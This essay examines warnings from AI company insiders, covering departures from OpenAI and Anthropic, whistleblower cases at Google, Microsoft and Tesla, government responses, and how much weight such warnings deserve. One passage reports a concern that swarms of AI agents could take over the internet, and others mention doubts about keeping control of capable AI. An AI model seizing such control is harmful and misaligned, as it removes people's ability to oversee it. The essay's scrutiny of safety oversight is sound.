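David Robinson's departure from OpenAI in October 2026 gave outsiders a reason to look harder at the safety reports they rely on. He wrote the reports for 12 launches over three and a half years at the company, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reports his view that OpenAI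 had thrived by trial and error, but that the stakes of the inevitable failures were growing with the technology. He wanted AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but he complained that the company moved too fast from launch to launch. He told Simon (2026), in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, that the culture was broken. A hurried culture may not break any rule that an employee could report, and it is harder for an outsider to verify than a shortage of computing power.

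OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems and working more with outside testers. That same week, it shelved the launch of a new Astra model that had failed the company's own safety tests, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. Nothing suggests that Robinson's essay caused the decision. OpenAI had already slowed its work on frontier models in August over safety concerns, as Albergotti (2026) discusses in *OpenAI needs to hit pause*. Both decisions weaken the idea that only a public warning can stop a release, though OpenAI made them after a serious failure had already alarmed the public.

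All six people named in AIWI's review of AI whistleblowers tried internal channels first. Doing so probably makes a public warning more credible, because a manager has had the chance to correct any mistake, but it also delays the warning. Robinson's 12 launches were three and a half months apart on average, so an employee who spent that long trying internal channels could easily warn the public only after the release she was worried about.

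Of the six, Jack Poulson came closest to giving a successful early warning. He spent about a month asking Google about Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine it was secretly building for China, then resigned and spoke publicly. AIWI credits him with contributing to the project's cancellation. Frances Haugen's testimony about Facebook helped shape major laws in the EU and Britain, but the documents she disclosed concerned harm that the company's products were already causing. Shane Jones warned about violent and sexual pictures from a Microsoft image generator that people could already use. Microsoft updated some safety features but kept it on the market. Lukasz Krupski raised safety concerns at Tesla after helping to prevent an incident. He won two legal cases and about £10,000, but remains unemployed.

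These cases show that insiders can change products and laws, at some harm to themselves. None of the six stopped the release of a dangerous frontier model. An anonymous disclosure from April 2025 is closer to a warning that could. Insiders said that OpenAI had cut its safety evaluations of flagship models from months to days and had tested earlier versions than those it released. They also said that testers had once found some dangerous abilities only two months into a six-month evaluation. If that is right, an evaluation lasting days could miss such abilities. A regulator could check these claims against the company's records.

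### When governments heard the warning

By September 2026 the warnings had reached national leaders. Days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for a slowdown. He worried that within six to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could become capable of taking over the entire internet. Altman asked for the government's help with international coordination. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that President Trump dismissed the danger as a hoax on 14 September and said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

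Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. He found this suspicious, but people are usually more believable when they argue against their own interest. The executives may still have had something to gain, since a slowdown for everyone could help whoever was ahead. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed with Trump that there was too much alarm. He also had an interest, because AI developers buy Nvidia's chips.

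Other governments resisted for different reasons. Chinese state media called the proposal an American strategy to contain China, and European governments said halting AI was not an option, according to *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026). A government could hold either view and still believe the danger was real. Later that month, the Trump administration reached the voluntary White House Accord with AI companies. But Amodei and Altman had wanted a coordinated slowdown, and their companies kept developing more powerful systems.

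### Repeated warnings, unusual leavers and mistaken insiders

Warnings from AI employees have become so frequent that people may stop responding to them. When Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024, he wrote that neither the company nor any other frontier developer was ready for highly capable AI, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that three months later Steven Adler, another former OpenAI safety researcher, called the race to build such systems a "very risky gamble". More departures and warnings followed in February 2026. When Coxon resigned that September, Gold and colleagues observed that his concerns were not new.

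Coxon's post still spread widely, so familiarity had not ended public interest. The bigger problem is that a general warning could apply to any model. Brundage did not think OpenAI's leaders would dispute his statement. If staff give such warnings about nearly every model, as in the last row of the table, hearing one raises the estimated chance of a hazard only from 10 to 10.5 percent. A statement that a named model failed a named test would be much more useful, since staff could not honestly say it of every model.

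A warning can carry more weight when several people give it, if each has separate evidence. With the figures for weak protection, one warning raises the estimate from 10 to 18 percent, and a second, independent warning would raise it to 31 percent. But if the second employee is worried mainly because she read the first one's post, the estimate should stay near 18 percent. Warnings from former colleagues who share friends, managers and research papers are rarely fully independent.

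People who resign are also not typical of those who stay. Goldman noted in 2024 that dozens of OpenAI employees still worked on safety after the departures that May, and asked whether they shared the concerns of those who had left and felt able to say so. Those who stayed may have been less worried, or they may have valued their influence, like the people who spoke to Gladstone. Some departures aren't warnings. Tech Brew (2026) reported that two co-founders who left xAI in February 2026 posted friendly farewells, and that Elon Musk implied he had pushed them out. Counting departures is therefore a poor way to measure how worried a company's staff are.

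Whether a former employee is typical matters less when she reports a fact that others can check. Leike may have been more worried than most of his colleagues, but that has no bearing on whether OpenAI gave his team the computing power it had promised. By contrast, a former employee's estimate of the chance of extinction depends heavily on her own judgement, and her knowledge of the company's models starts to go out of date the day she leaves.

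Some insiders must also be wrong, since they disagree about whether people can keep control of much more capable AI. Even an accurate account can change before it reaches the public. Gold and colleagues reported that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at under 10 percent, while others reported that he said more than 10 percent. He later added that, according to Anthropic's own risk report, present AI had little chance of gaining such power. Many readers of his first post probably missed this qualification.

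The absence of a catastrophe so far is some evidence against the most pessimistic insiders, though people disagree about how much. Edouard Harris, who co-wrote the Gladstone report, said that people at the frontier compared their work to Russian roulette, in which surviving one pull of the trigger encourages another. If each release carried a one in six chance of disaster, the first ten would all be safe only 16 percent of the time, so ten safe releases should make people doubt that the risk is so high. Those ten releases would be less reassuring about an eleventh model that was far more capable.

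A warning can deserve a response even if it is probably wrong. Suppose a warning means there is an 18 percent chance of a hazard. A delay that costs $100 million and reliably exposes the hazard would be worthwhile if the hazard would otherwise cause more than $550 million of damage. During the delay, someone has to examine the model, with enough access to find the fault and enough authority to block the model's use until the company fixes it.
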